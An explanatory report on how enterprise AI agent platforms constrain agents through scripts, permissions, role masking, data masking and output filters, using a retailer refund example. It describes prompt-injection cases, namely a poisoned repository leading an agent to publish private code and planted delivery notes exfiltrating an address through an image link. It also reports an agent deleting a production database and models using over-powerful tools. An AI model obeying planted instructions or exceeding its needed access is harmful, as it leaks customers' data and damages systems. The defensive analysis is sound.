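Salesforce recommends the block after reasoning as a "guardrail layer", where code can enforce business rules whatever the model has produced. But the engine leaves the reasoning loop immediately and skips this block entirely when the model decides to show an action's output to the customer. The agent can show this output if a maker has marked the action as displayable. Salesforce documents the skipping as known behaviour.

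The retailer could lose money this way. Suppose the block after reasoning adds each refund to a running total for the order, and the $200 ceiling applies to this total. The retailer has also made the refund action displayable so that customers see a confirmation. A customer receives $130 for a broken coffee machine, and the model shows the confirmation. The engine then skips the block after reasoning, so the total stays at zero and the customer can get another $130 despite the ceiling. Because the skip depends on whether the model shows the output, the total might be correct in every test and wrong in production.

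Salesforce advises makers to move essential logic into the first block of the next topic. But that code doesn't run if the conversation never reaches another topic, for example because the customer closes the chat window after the refund. It would be safer for the refund action to update the running total as part of the payment.

An administrator at the company Datasite says in Salesforce's *Refreshed Agentforce Guide Captures a Year of Innovation and Script Success* that a script will run "100% of the time every time". This fairly describes the block that runs before reasoning, but not the one that runs after it.

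### Fixed steps in Copilot Studio and ServiceNow

Kharrat and van Leuken's guide to Agentforce once listed five levels of control and now lists a sixth, Agent Script. At the first level, the agent has only topics and actions with descriptions. The next four levels add instructions, company data, variables, and actions that run code or prebuilt automations. At the fifth level, code fixes what happens inside an action, but the model decides whether and when to call it. Agent Script lets code make that decision too.

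An agent flow in Copilot Studio is at the fifth level of this scale. It is a fixed automation that an agent can call as a tool. If the retailer puts the eligibility check and the payment into one flow in that order, the check will run before the payment every time. The planner still controls whether the flow starts, and it supplies the input values unless the maker sets them to come from another source.

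The retailer can also fix the steps around the flow by hiding the flow from the planner and calling it only from a strictly authored topic, as it could with the refund action. For less risky work, Microsoft describes two other layers of control. In one, the planner works freely between fixed checkpoints, and in the other, it composes its own plan. Copilot Studio can also run a maker's logic after the model drafts an answer and before the customer sees it, for instance to remove something from the text. Microsoft warns that heavy use of this option may mean the rule belongs in the main instructions. The option comes too late to enforce a rule about payments, because the plan has already run.

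ServiceNow advises companies to first choose between a workflow and an agent for the whole job, rather than for each step. A company would use a workflow for predictable work, such as routine password resets, and an agent for a fault that nobody has seen before. This makes auditing simpler because no model takes part in the routine job. The approach works less well for a refund, where the customer's explanation may be unpredictable but the payment rules are fixed. In that case, a company can have an agent handle the explanation and a workflow handle the payment, which is close to what Microsoft and Salesforce suggest.

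Companies were already restricting their agents this way before Agent Script became generally available. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies of agents in real use. In its survey, 68% of deployed agents carried out fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene.

### Whether this rebuilds the rigid chatbot

One objection is that companies gave up scripted chatbots for good reasons, and vendors are now selling the scripts again. One reason was the cost of upkeep, which Microsoft's own guidance acknowledges. In October 2025, Mui similarly warned that "if/else" rules quickly turn into tangled logic that is hard to test. Agent Script consists partly of such rules. Salesforce itself describes its fully scripted returns agent as a workflow with a language model on top, and this agent can't handle a customer who has two orders to return.

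Salesforce replies that only some of the steps need to be fixed. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" is acceptable in each step. Code should decide whether a customer is verified, because that question has a right answer, but the model can choose how to ask for an order number in a friendly way, since many wordings would work. Salesforce similarly warns architects that assigning too much to code makes an agent rigid and expensive to maintain, while assigning too little makes it unpredictable.

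This answers the part of the objection about language. A scripted agent needs conditions only for the operations that could do damage, whereas the old chatbot needed a branch for each thing a customer might say. If customers complain about a kettle in new ways, nobody has to write a new script. But people still have to update the script when the rules change. If the retailer starts to accept returns without a receipt, someone has to find every condition that involves a receipt, and the dependencies between conditions can be as hard to follow as the branches of a decision tree.

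Software may take over some of the work of writing scripted steps. Salesforce expects AI coding tools to write most Agent Script, and those tools can learn from the published language. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes extracting fixed workflows from records of what agents did. At first, agents handle a task using 10,000 to 50,000 tokens each time. Once the same solution has proved reliable, the system turns it into code that runs without a language model and so uses no tokens. This reduces the work of writing the steps, but somebody still has to check the rules before they become permanent, because what an agent did in the past may not be what the company wanted.

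Salesforce is meanwhile giving some agents more freedom. Rijo reports that when a salesperson asks the agent Hunter to rescue deals at risk, it sets a measurable goal, draws up a plan, and decides when to act alone and when to ask for approval. Makers can still add fixed rules in Agent Script, but Salesforce did not explain in its announcement how to configure when Hunter must ask for approval. Marshall, a back-office agent that Salesforce released on the same day, follows fixed steps and records every action.

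### Experiments with scripted and free agents

No published experiment compares an Agentforce agent with and without Agent Script. Several researchers have tested scripted or guided agents on other systems, but they use those terms for anything from ordinary code to a second language model.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares a free agent with a guided one on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The free agent, running on OpenAI's GPT 5.4, had a written policy and decided each step itself. For the guided agent, a second copy of the model compared the conversation with a flowchart of the policy before each reply and told the agent what to do next. Ordinary software stored the position in the flowchart. Each task was run four times and counted as passed only if every run succeeded.

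| Tasks | Share of the policy that prescribes an order of steps | Free agent | Guided agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114) | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms (114) | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

The guide helped most with the telecoms tasks, in which the agent has to diagnose a fault, give an instruction and verify the result, in that order. The difference in retail was not statistically significant. A further test put the flowchart in the agent's prompt, without the guide, to see whether the agent could follow it on its own. The agent passed one of 19 telecoms tasks that required a change, the same number as without the flowchart. With the guide it passed 13. This supports Salesforce's view that better instructions alone are not enough.

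The guide was not an enforced limit, however. A language model judged whether each step was complete. The software blocked the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but an agent that ignored the warning and tried again could make the change.

The same experiment tested ToolGuard, a set of checks that run as ordinary code before an action, but only for the airline. In single runs, these checks raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a permitted change. By the stricter count over four runs, the agent with coded checks did slightly better than the free agent, at 52% against 46%. So the checks stopped forbidden actions but did not help the agent complete permitted ones. A retailer that only adds conditions to its refund action could likewise issue fewer wrong refunds but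 fail to refund more customers who qualify.

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Agent Script. They compared an agent that received an entire procedure in a single prompt with one that software led through the procedure step by step. The software gave the model only the instructions and tools for the current step and chose the next step by fixed rules. Over 703 simulated conversations about online orders, loans and telephone services, GPT-4o scored 0.717 out of 1 with the scripted steps and 0.564 with the single prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.649 with the scripted steps, more than GPT-4o scored with the single prompt.

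GPT-4o's improvement came almost entirely from conversations in which something went wrong. When everything went smoothly, the two agents scored 0.873 and 0.871. When a tool failed, the scripted agent scored 0.857 and the free one 0.511, often because the free agent carried on as though the tool had worked. The scoring favours scripts, since a conversation gets zero if a single tool call is missing, unnecessary or out of order, even if the customer ends up with the right result. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which runs scripted agents of this kind for its clients.

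*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) found advantages both to scripting the steps and to letting the model choose them when translating old business programs into a modern language. The two conditions used the same models, prompts, tools and programs. Scripted control gave slightly more accurate output on average (96.6% against 96.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5), had better worst-case results, and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. Letting the model choose the steps more often produced a program that passed every test, in 91.8% of runs against 90.2% with the same model. An agent that can decide to try another repair will sometimes fix a translation after a fixed sequence would have stopped. Code translation also comes with automatic tests that reveal mistakes, and refund conversations usually lack such tests.

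*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference. Its system ran an expert's procedure as code and called Claude Sonnet 4 only for limited tasks within it. This system passed 35.56% of tests, while the best earlier system passed 18% with the same model. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the script may not account for all of the gain.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models need less guidance. Kang and colleagues repeated the airline tasks with two other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best free agent, with a success rate of 72%, and gained 6 percentage points from the guide. GPT 5.4 gained 16 points from a starting rate of 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 20 from 48%. Claude had fewer failures to correct, but the guide also removed a smaller share of them, about 21% compared with 30% for GPT 5.4 and 38% for Gemini. *Workflows vs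 Agents for Code Translation* (2025) also found that the choice between the two designs mattered little for the largest model, which had 235 billion parameters. Balaji and colleagues' results were less consistent, because GPT-4o gained less from the script than GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but Llama 3.3, the weakest free agent, gained the least.

Kang and colleagues tested the other models only on the airline's policy, which rarely prescribes an order of steps. Nobody has reported whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would also need less help with the telecoms tasks, the most relevant case, where GPT 5.4 needed the most help. GPT 5.4, the newest model in any of these experiments, came out in March 2026.

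*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that better models would not remove the need for scripted steps, because a model asked what to do next always draws from a range of possible answers. Its example is a program that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A three-line loop visits all eight pages every time, however long they are, but a model that controls the loop itself may lose count. A stronger model will lose count less often, which may be good enough for a report on web pages. A bank has to decide whether it is good enough for a balance check, when a few lines of script can make sure the check always runs.

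## Whose permissions an agent uses

Action lists and scripts control which operations an agent can request. To perform one, the software also needs a user account in the business system that holds the records. This account is the agent's run-as identity, and the business system checks what the account may read and change. If the account has no right to pay refunds, a refund will fail even when the action is on the agent's list and every scripted condition is met. This is an enforced limit because the model can't change the account's permissions.

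Who may start the agent is a separate decision from which identity it uses, and ServiceNow has the most detailed settings for both.

### Who may start an agent on ServiceNow

ServiceNow gives people permissions through roles, such as one for reading orders and another for paying refunds. An access control list determines who can start an agent. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, makers can admit people with at least one of the listed roles (the default), anyone who has signed in, or the public, including guests. ServiceNow warns that people often mistake these lists for limits on what the agent can do.

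Some tools have their own access lists, which can block people who should be able to use the agent. If an agent runs with the user's roles, those roles must allow access to every tool attached to the agent, including tools the request doesn't need. A trainee without the role for the refund tool therefore couldn't use the agent to look up an order. The retailer would have to build a second agent without the refund tool.

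ServiceNow releases before Australia let people start an agent that has no access list. Copies newly set up on the Australia release block this, but companies that upgrade to Australia keep the old behaviour until an administrator opts in to the new one. Companies that adopted agents early are therefore the most likely to have some that anyone can start.

### What the agent may do once started

In ServiceNow, the maker sets an agent's run-as identity to either a dynamic user (the person who started the agent) or an AI user (the agent's own account, with fixed roles). The dynamic user is the default, and the AI user is meant for agents that need permissions their users lack.

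For a dynamic user, the maker can narrow the agent's roles further through role masking, which some of ServiceNow's pages call role filtering. The agent keeps only the user's roles that are also on an approved list. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that a mask can remove roles but never add any. If the approved list includes the refund role but the trainee doesn't have it, the agent doesn't get it either. Masking isn't available for an AI user, which keeps all its roles.

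An agent that starts automatically has no user whose roles it could take. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says that such an agent runs in a system session and that masking still applies there.

ServiceNow introduced these controls gradually. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that since the Zurich Patch 1 and Yokohama Patch 6 releases, makers have had to set an access list and choose an identity. Role masking became a required setting in December 2025, nine months after ServiceNow made its agent builder generally available.

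A mask can also widen over time. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes agents shared by several business units, each of which adds its required roles to the approved list. If the finance team added a payroll role for its own work, the agent would also get that role when used by a customer service administrator who has it. Someone has to review the whole list, because each team may know only why its own entry is there.

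### A trainee and an administrator

Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent on ServiceNow for its own staff. The trainee has a role for reading orders. The administrator has that role and others for paying refunds, deleting orders and reading payroll. The approved list for masking contains only the roles for reading orders and paying refunds, and the AI user has the same two. Both people may start the agent, and the refund tool has no access list of its own. The agent's account would then have these permissions:

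| Run-as identity | Started by the trainee | Started by the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic user, no masking | Read orders | Read orders and payroll, pay refunds, delete orders |
| Dynamic user with masking | Read orders | Read orders, pay refunds |
| AI user | Read orders, pay refunds | Read orders, pay refunds |

Unless the retailer masks the administrator's role, an agent the administrator starts has permission to read payroll, but neither of its two tools can do so. If a colleague later adds a tool that searches any table in the database, the agent could use that permission to retrieve salaries.

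With the AI user, the trainee can use the agent to pay refunds that the trainee has no right to pay directly. The retailer may want this, since the refund tool still rejects anything above $200. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a less welcome case, in which a developer with no access to a code repository asks an agent with company-wide credentials to fetch the repository's contents. Anyone who takes over that developer's account can do the same. Of these settings, only the access list still distinguishes between the trainee and the administrator under an AI user, so it matters more than under a dynamic user.

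Microsoft has a similar design for agents in Business Central, its accounting and operations software. In a preview feature, an agent has only the permissions shared by its own account and the user who scheduled the task. Microsoft notes that if the agent asks for help and a different person answers, the task continues with that person's permissions. An administrator who answers a question from a trainee's agent could therefore unintentionally give it more access.

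### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

A maker who adds a tool to a Copilot Studio agent chooses whether the tool signs in to the service it connects to with the maker's credentials or those of the person using the agent. Microsoft recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as a weather forecast, and the user's when people have access to different data.

An agent that uses its maker's credentials gives everyone the same access, as one that runs as an AI user does. But the maker's account belongs to a person and has whatever permissions that person's job requires. If the retailer's administrator builds the refund agent this way, the trainee can do anything that the agent's tools and the administrator's account together allow. Microsoft warns that this can expose data or capabilities to the wrong people, though it enables both options by default.

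Administrators can now block agents from using the maker's credentials. A Microsoft notice republished by itelio, an IT company, set general availability for 25 August 2026, with the block off by default. Turning it on for an environment, the workspace in which a company groups its agents and data, affects every existing agent there. Users then have to sign in themselves, and agents that start on a schedule or after an event fail because nobody is there to sign in. Microsoft says event-triggered agents, and the tools they call, can use only the maker's credentials.

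The agents that act with the least supervision therefore depend on the maker's credentials, the option Microsoft warns about. A company can limit the risk by putting these agents in a separate environment and blocking the maker's credentials everywhere else. In October 2026, Microsoft introduced agents with their own accounts, which may eventually be a better solution.

In Agentforce, an agent for employees runs as the logged-in employee. A customer service agent in a public chat runs as a dedicated agent user, because the customer has no account in the company's Salesforce system.

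That account has to be able to read every customer's orders, since any customer might write in, so its permissions can't prevent one customer from seeing another's order. If the look-up action accepts any order number, someone who guesses a valid one could get a stranger's address. The retailer has to write the action's code so that it verifies the customer and returns only that customer's orders.

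### What Microsoft Entra Agent ID adds

Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage accounts and sign-ins for Microsoft's products. Entra Agent ID adds a type of account made for AI agents. HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026) gives 1 May 2026 as Agent ID's general availability date.

Each agent identity has an identifier and a display name, and can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. Microsoft says the agent has no credentials of its own and relies on a blueprint to obtain access tokens for it. The blueprint is also a template for a class of agents and sets their permissions and policies. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint immediately shuts down every agent created from it.

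Copilot Studio can automatically assign these identities to new agents, a feature Microsoft labelled a preview. Entra then logs the agents' sign-ins. According to a later version of the documentation, administrators can see in Entra which connectors (links to other services) an agent may use. Microsoft says they can also set conditions on this access, such as requiring the agent to connect from a certain network.

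Separate identities also make it easier to investigate mistakes. If an agent uses the administrator's account to pay a wrong refund, the payment may appear in the log under the administrator's name. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, recommends separate accounts in *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, both for this reason and to prevent a misconfigured agent from taking on a person's role. AWS also recommends giving these accounts only the permissions the agent needs. If a retailer copied all the administrator's permissions to the agent's new account, the agent's actions would be easier to trace, but it could still do just as much harm.

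### Whether the user's own permissions are safe

A common argument for the dynamic user is that the agent can't do anything its user couldn't already do. This is true of access, and it prevents the trainee from gaining permissions through the agent. But the argument depends on the user's permissions being a good measure of what the user would do.

People and programs usually have far more access than they use. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* examined 209 million identities in its customers' clouds and found that they used only 2% of the 51,000 permissions granted to them. Half of the permissions were high-risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. Both figures come from software infrastructure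 and may differ for a shop's staff.

Unused permissions do little damage as long as nobody has a reason to use them. An administrator who could read everyone's salary probably won't, because the job doesn't call for it and colleagues would object. An agent with the same access may open payroll because a request seems to require it, or because someone has planted an instruction in text it reads.

Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack of the second kind on coding assistants connected to GitHub. A user who signs in with a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can change data. Summarising the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found,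 without exceeding the user's permissions.

Agents also leave less time to notice a mistake. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. A person could have made the same mistake, but would probably have taken longer to delete both the database and the backups, and might have stopped partway.

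Amazon interpreted a similar incident differently. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage of AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The Decoder reports that Amazon also considered the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

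The incident is a reason against giving agents their users' permissions, because nobody had noticed that the permissions were too broad before the agent used them. Amazon may still be right that the same permissions would have been dangerous with any tool. The company later required peer review for access to production systems.

### Research on narrower permissions

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access needed for the job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that for agents, the principle has to cover which tools are visible, whether the current step needs a tool, what values the agent passes to it, and how much data the tool returns. Role masking is coarser, since a role for reading orders gives access to every order even when a customer is asking about only one.

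In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much a company could reduce an agent's permissions by setting them for each task. The test used 100 tasks from a fictional company with 15 permissions, weighted from 1 to 3 by risk, for a total of 31 points. A fixed limit for each department removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9% of the total. Adding a small language model that predicted the necessary permissions from the task description raised this to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

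However, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the score counts these errors as reductions in risk. Noyan had set a standard for practical use that this rate be below 10%, and no version of the system met it. Role masking, like the department limit, doesn't change from task to task. But a mask for an agent with a single job can be much tighter than a limit for a whole department, so the 27.9% probably understates what masking can achieve.

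One way to avoid blocking legitimate work is to let permissions change during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task, such as allowing messages only to a particular colleague. Ordinary software checks every tool call against these rules. The language model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. The software automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions, but requires approval for changes that widen them.

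Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, web pages and files. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent remained about as useful. The test was demanding because the researchers set the system to approve every request for wider permissions. Only 6% of the permission changes were such requests, so a person could plausibly review them, and reviewing them reduced successful attacks to zero.

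Some models use more access than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any one of the six tools could complete the task. Six models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

Temporary failures made this worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Two connection errors in the order look-up might be enough to make the refund agent try a general database tool, if it had one.

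Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so after failures. General safety training did not reliably help. It made one model, Qwen2.5-7B, much more likely to refuse harmful requests but raised its unnecessary use of powerful tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, also trained a small model for this purpose and reduced errors involving excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend using such training alongside permission checks, not instead of them. An agent that rarely uses its excess permissions can still use them if someone plants the right instruction.

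Narrow permissions also have a drawback, because the agent has to ask for more whenever a task requires them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests, which suggests that many people approve them without much thought. The researchers propose giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time, at a price that the model can see when it plans. The price would rise with the permission's power and the number of risky properties already present in the session.

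In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent may never combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or send them outside. The price multiplier is 1.5 with one of these properties and 3 with two, and software blocks the third at any price. The retailer's refund agent would probably break this rule in an ordinary conversation, since it reads a stranger's message, opens an order with a home address and then pays out money. The retailer would have to relax the rule or move the payment out of the agent's session. The researchers have not yet tested whether models would take the prices into account.

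## Data masking, retention limits and output filters

An account's permissions determine which records an agent can open. Once a refund agent opens an order, the customer's name and address become part of a prompt, which the platform may send to a language model run by another company. Vendors often group the protections at this stage under the name "trust boundary" or "data boundary", but they do different things. Data masking limits what personal information the model receives, retention limits restrict how long the model's provider can keep it, and output filters check what the model writes back.

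| Question | Main controls | For the address on the kettle order |
|---|---|---|
| What may the model see? | Permissions and masking | Does the model receive "14 Mill Lane" or a placeholder? |
| What may the model's provider keep? | Retention agreements | Does the provider still have a copy after answering? |
| What may the agent send out? | Checks in actions, connector policies, link lists, output filters | Who receives the address? |

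Customers find this confusing too. In IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce’s data privacy*, Evan Dunn, head of marketing at TitanX, asked whether a company's data stays under Salesforce's control or some of it goes to another vendor's model.

### One prompt through Salesforce's trust layer

A trust layer is a set of services between a company's data and the language model. Salesforce's version is the Einstein Trust Layer. Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* traces a prompt on its way to the model, and Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* traces the reply on its way back. Both use the example of Service Replies, a feature that suggests answers to a company's human staff. If a member of the retailer's staff used it to answer Ana Silva, the customer with the cracked kettle, the prompt would go through these steps:

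1. The software fills in a template with Silva's name, address and order, and a passage from the returns policy. It retrieves only what the employee's permissions allow. This keeps payroll out of the prompt, but not another customer's order if the employee can read all orders.
2. The software masks personal data, replacing "Ana Silva" with a placeholder such as NAME_1. The model's provider doesn't receive the details that the software recognises, but does receive any that it misses.
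3. The software adds instructions, such as not to answer without supporting data. Salesforce calls this prompt defence. It makes prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read, less likely to succeed. It is only an instructed limit.
4. The prompt goes to the outside model. The provider has agreed not to keep the prompt or the reply, which reduces the risk of a later leak. The agreement doesn't affect what the reply contains.
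5. A filter scores the reply for toxicity, such as hate, violence or profanity. It doesn't look for false statements or for data that the reader shouldn't have.
6. The software puts the real values back into the reply. This step makes the reply readable and protects nothing.
7. An audit log stores the prompt, the unfiltered reply and the toxicity scores. The retailer can use it to investigate a mistake afterwards. It is also another copy of Silva's data, which the retailer has to protect.

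The employee then reads the suggested reply and decides whether to send it. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* recommends that a person check responses in most cases, and says companies are "ultimately responsible" for what they share with customers. The refund agent sends its replies without this check and also skips the second step.

### Why Salesforce's agents work without masking

Salesforce disabled data masking for Agentforce because it slowed agents down and interfered with their planning and actions, according to the company's *LLM Data Masking*. Many customers had also reported less accurate answers. In late November 2026, the training material still described masking as "currently disabled for agents". Masking remains available for simpler features such as Service Replies.

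Masking is also off for any prompt template that an agent calls as an action, according to a Salesforce help article cited in *Agentforce Data Governance* by Atlan, a company that sells data management software. A template that summarises a complaint could therefore hide Silva's name from the model when an employee runs it but reveal the name when the agent runs it.

Other descriptions could lead a buyer to expect that masking covers agents. Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* lists configurable masking among the trust layer's safeguards, and Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer* mentions masked data in the records of agents' conversations. Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise online, also reported that the layer removes personal data from agents' prompts. These are general accounts, but the pages that discuss masking in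 detail all say that agents are an exception, so a company should assume that its Agentforce agents send real names and addresses to the model.

Masking can spoil an answer even in a simple feature. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* describes a user who asks for help downloading the Amazon app. The software masks "Amazon" as a company name, so the model can't tell which app the user means. In a second example, the software mistakes a ten-digit sales order number for a US phone number. Similarly, in the sample prompt in Salesforce's training course, a credit card placeholder replaces the words "Cumulus credit card", although they contain no card number.

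Such errors matter more for an agent because it acts on what it reads. If the retailer's order numbers had ten digits, the model might see a phone number where it expected an order number, and ask Silva for the order number again. Placeholders would work for some tasks, such as requesting a delivery to ADDRESS_1, where the software could insert the real address before running the action. But if it saw only placeholders, the model couldn't judge whether "14 Mill Lane" and "14 Mill Ln, Flat 2" are the same place. Salesforce gives the example of an agent that has to find accounts similar to a given one, which it can't do if the details that make them similar are hidden.

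Other vendors do mask data for agents. ServiceNow's *Data protection* (2026) says the company's masking covers "prompts, skills, and agentic executions", and customers can choose which types of data to hide. UiPath, which sells automation software, also replaces personal data in agents' prompts, and its *PII masking* says this does not reduce the model's performance. Salesforce's experience and UiPath's claim could be compatible, since an agent that copies details from one form to another needs their real values less than one that compares customers.

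How well masking works also depends on how the software finds personal data. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Data Privacy for Now Assist* (2025) described a system that relied entirely on regular expressions, which are patterns such as "sixteen digits in a row". These work well for card numbers but poorly for names, which have no fixed pattern. By March 2026, ServiceNow's *Data Privacy for Now Assist* (2026) listed a second method, named entity recognition, in which a model uses context to identify names and places. This method requires an additional licence and can process only a limited amount of data. A company without that licence may therefore have masking turned on and still send most names unmasked to the language model.

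Without masking, the retailer can still reduce what the model sees by leaving data out of an action's result. The refund agent doesn't need card numbers, so the order look-up shouldn't return them. Salesforce warns that some rules, such as the card industry's data security standard, may forbid showing certain data to a language model, even if the model's provider keeps none of it. Atlan describes another option, in which Data 360, Salesforce's data platform, hides sensitive fields when the agent queries them. The agent never receives the real values, so it can't disclose or use them.

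### What zero retention covers

Salesforce's zero-retention agreements, which it calls the "first line of defense" for agents' data, bar outside providers such as OpenAI from storing prompts or replies or using them to train models. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and replies for a while to look for abuse, so Salesforce has taken over that monitoring. The company has also announced versions of Anthropic's Claude models that run inside Salesforce's own network boundary, so prompts would not leave it.

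Zero retention is a promise in a contract, so the retailer can't test it by trying to break it, as it can with the refund limit in an action's code. The promise also applies only to the provider, and Salesforce keeps the whole exchange in its audit log.

Suppose a stranger finds Silva's order number, perhaps on a discarded parcel label, types it into the retailer's chat and asks where the order is going. The retailer forgot to make the look-up action verify the customer, so the action returns Silva's record. The model writes "Your kettle is on its way to 14 Mill Lane", and the agent sends the reply. The provider then deletes the prompt and the reply, as agreed, but the stranger already has Silva's address.

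Masking wouldn't have helped either. The model would have written "Your kettle is on its way to ADDRESS_1", and the software would have restored the address before the stranger saw it. The toxicity filter would have let the polite sentence through, and the audit log would only have recorded the disclosure. The missing check in the look-up action would have prevented it.

ServiceNow itself may keep customers' data, as well as outside providers. According to its *User data usage policy for Now Assist*, the data centres that run its models delete inputs and outputs as soon as they have produced a response. But ServiceNow also has a data-sharing programme that uses customers' data to improve its own models. Companies can opt out, and they can appoint a "data steward" to make these decisions. A company that asks only about outside providers could miss this setting.

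### Microsoft's data policies and sensitivity labels

Microsoft's data policies restrict which services an agent may combine. An administrator places each of Copilot Studio's connectors to other services in a business, non-business or blocked group. An agent can't use blocked connectors or combine business connectors with non-business ones. If the retailer classifies its order database as business and a social network as non-business, an agent that reads orders can't post to that network, whatever its instructions are.

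This limit is enforced, but it doesn't examine the data. If the email connector is also in the business group, the agent can read Silva's order and email it to the wrong person. Moving the email connector to the non-business group would prevent this, but would also stop the agent from sending order confirmations. Administrators can use the same policies to block some ways of publishing an agent, including chat without a sign-in. Blocking chat without a sign-in would be sensible for agents that serve employees, but it would shut down the retailer's public refund agent.

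Sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", apply to individual documents. When an agent answers from a labelled document, Copilot Studio can show the label with the answer, but only to warn the reader. A label can also encrypt the document and specify who may view it or copy from it. The agent then can't use the document to answer someone who lacks those rights. Labels are useful for an employee agent that searches contracts and reports. They are less useful for the refund agent, because its data comes from order records and its customers have no accounts in the retailer's Microsoft system.

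### What output filters do

An output filter examines a model's text before anyone else receives it. According to Salesforce, its toxicity filter combines a list of profane words with a small language model trained on 2.3 million texts, and it supports six languages. The filter mainly produces scores. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* explains that developers who call a model through this interface receive the scores and a flag and decide what to do with them, so a reply with a high score goes through unless the developer has written a rule to stop it. Salesforce also warns that unflagged text may still be harmful and that the filter has trouble with regional language.

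ServiceNow's filter, Now Assist Guardian, has three parts with different coverage. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026) describes them as follows:

| Part | Where it applies | What happens after a detection |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | Certain ready-made features | Guardian logs it, and blocks it if the company chooses |
| Prompt injection | All generative AI features | Guardian logs it, and blocks it if the company chooses |
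| Sensitive topics, such as pay or workplace safety | Conversations with ServiceNow's Virtual Agent | Guardian offers a person or a formal case instead |

By default, Guardian only keeps a log, so the user still receives the offensive text. Detection of offensive content became the default only recently, with Patch 3 of the Australia release, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist release notes*. Users can also bypass the filter for sensitive topics by selecting "Proceed, not sensitive". This is reasonable for someone whose question about pay is really about a broken payroll website, but it makes the filter only advisory.

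*ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, by ServiceNow employee MdKamranA, explains how detection works. A small, fast model from Virtue AI scans each text. If it flags a text, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reviews the decision and can overturn it. This reduces false alarms but can't reduce misses, because the larger model reviews only the texts that the first one flags.

These filters check wording, and a harmful request can be worded politely. MdKamranA's example is "I have manager approval, process my $10,000 reimbursement." Nothing in the sentence is offensive, and it may be true. ServiceNow plans a version that would look up the approval in the company's records and block the request if there was none. A company can already build this check into the action that pays the money. Blocking an agent's reply also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so if the refund agent pays a customer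 before its reply fails a filter, the customer keeps the money.

Salesforce has a stricter output limit for web links. An attacker could plant an instruction in an order's delivery notes that makes the agent include an image in its reply, with Silva's address in the image's URL. When a browser tries to load the image, it sends her address to the attacker's server. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that, from 8 September 2025, agents can use only links to domains that an administrator has approved. Software enforces the list regardless of what the model writes. But the list doesn't stop the agent from writing an address in plain text, and it fails if an attacker gains control of an approved domain, for example because the retailer let its registration lapse.

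### How often masking and filters fail

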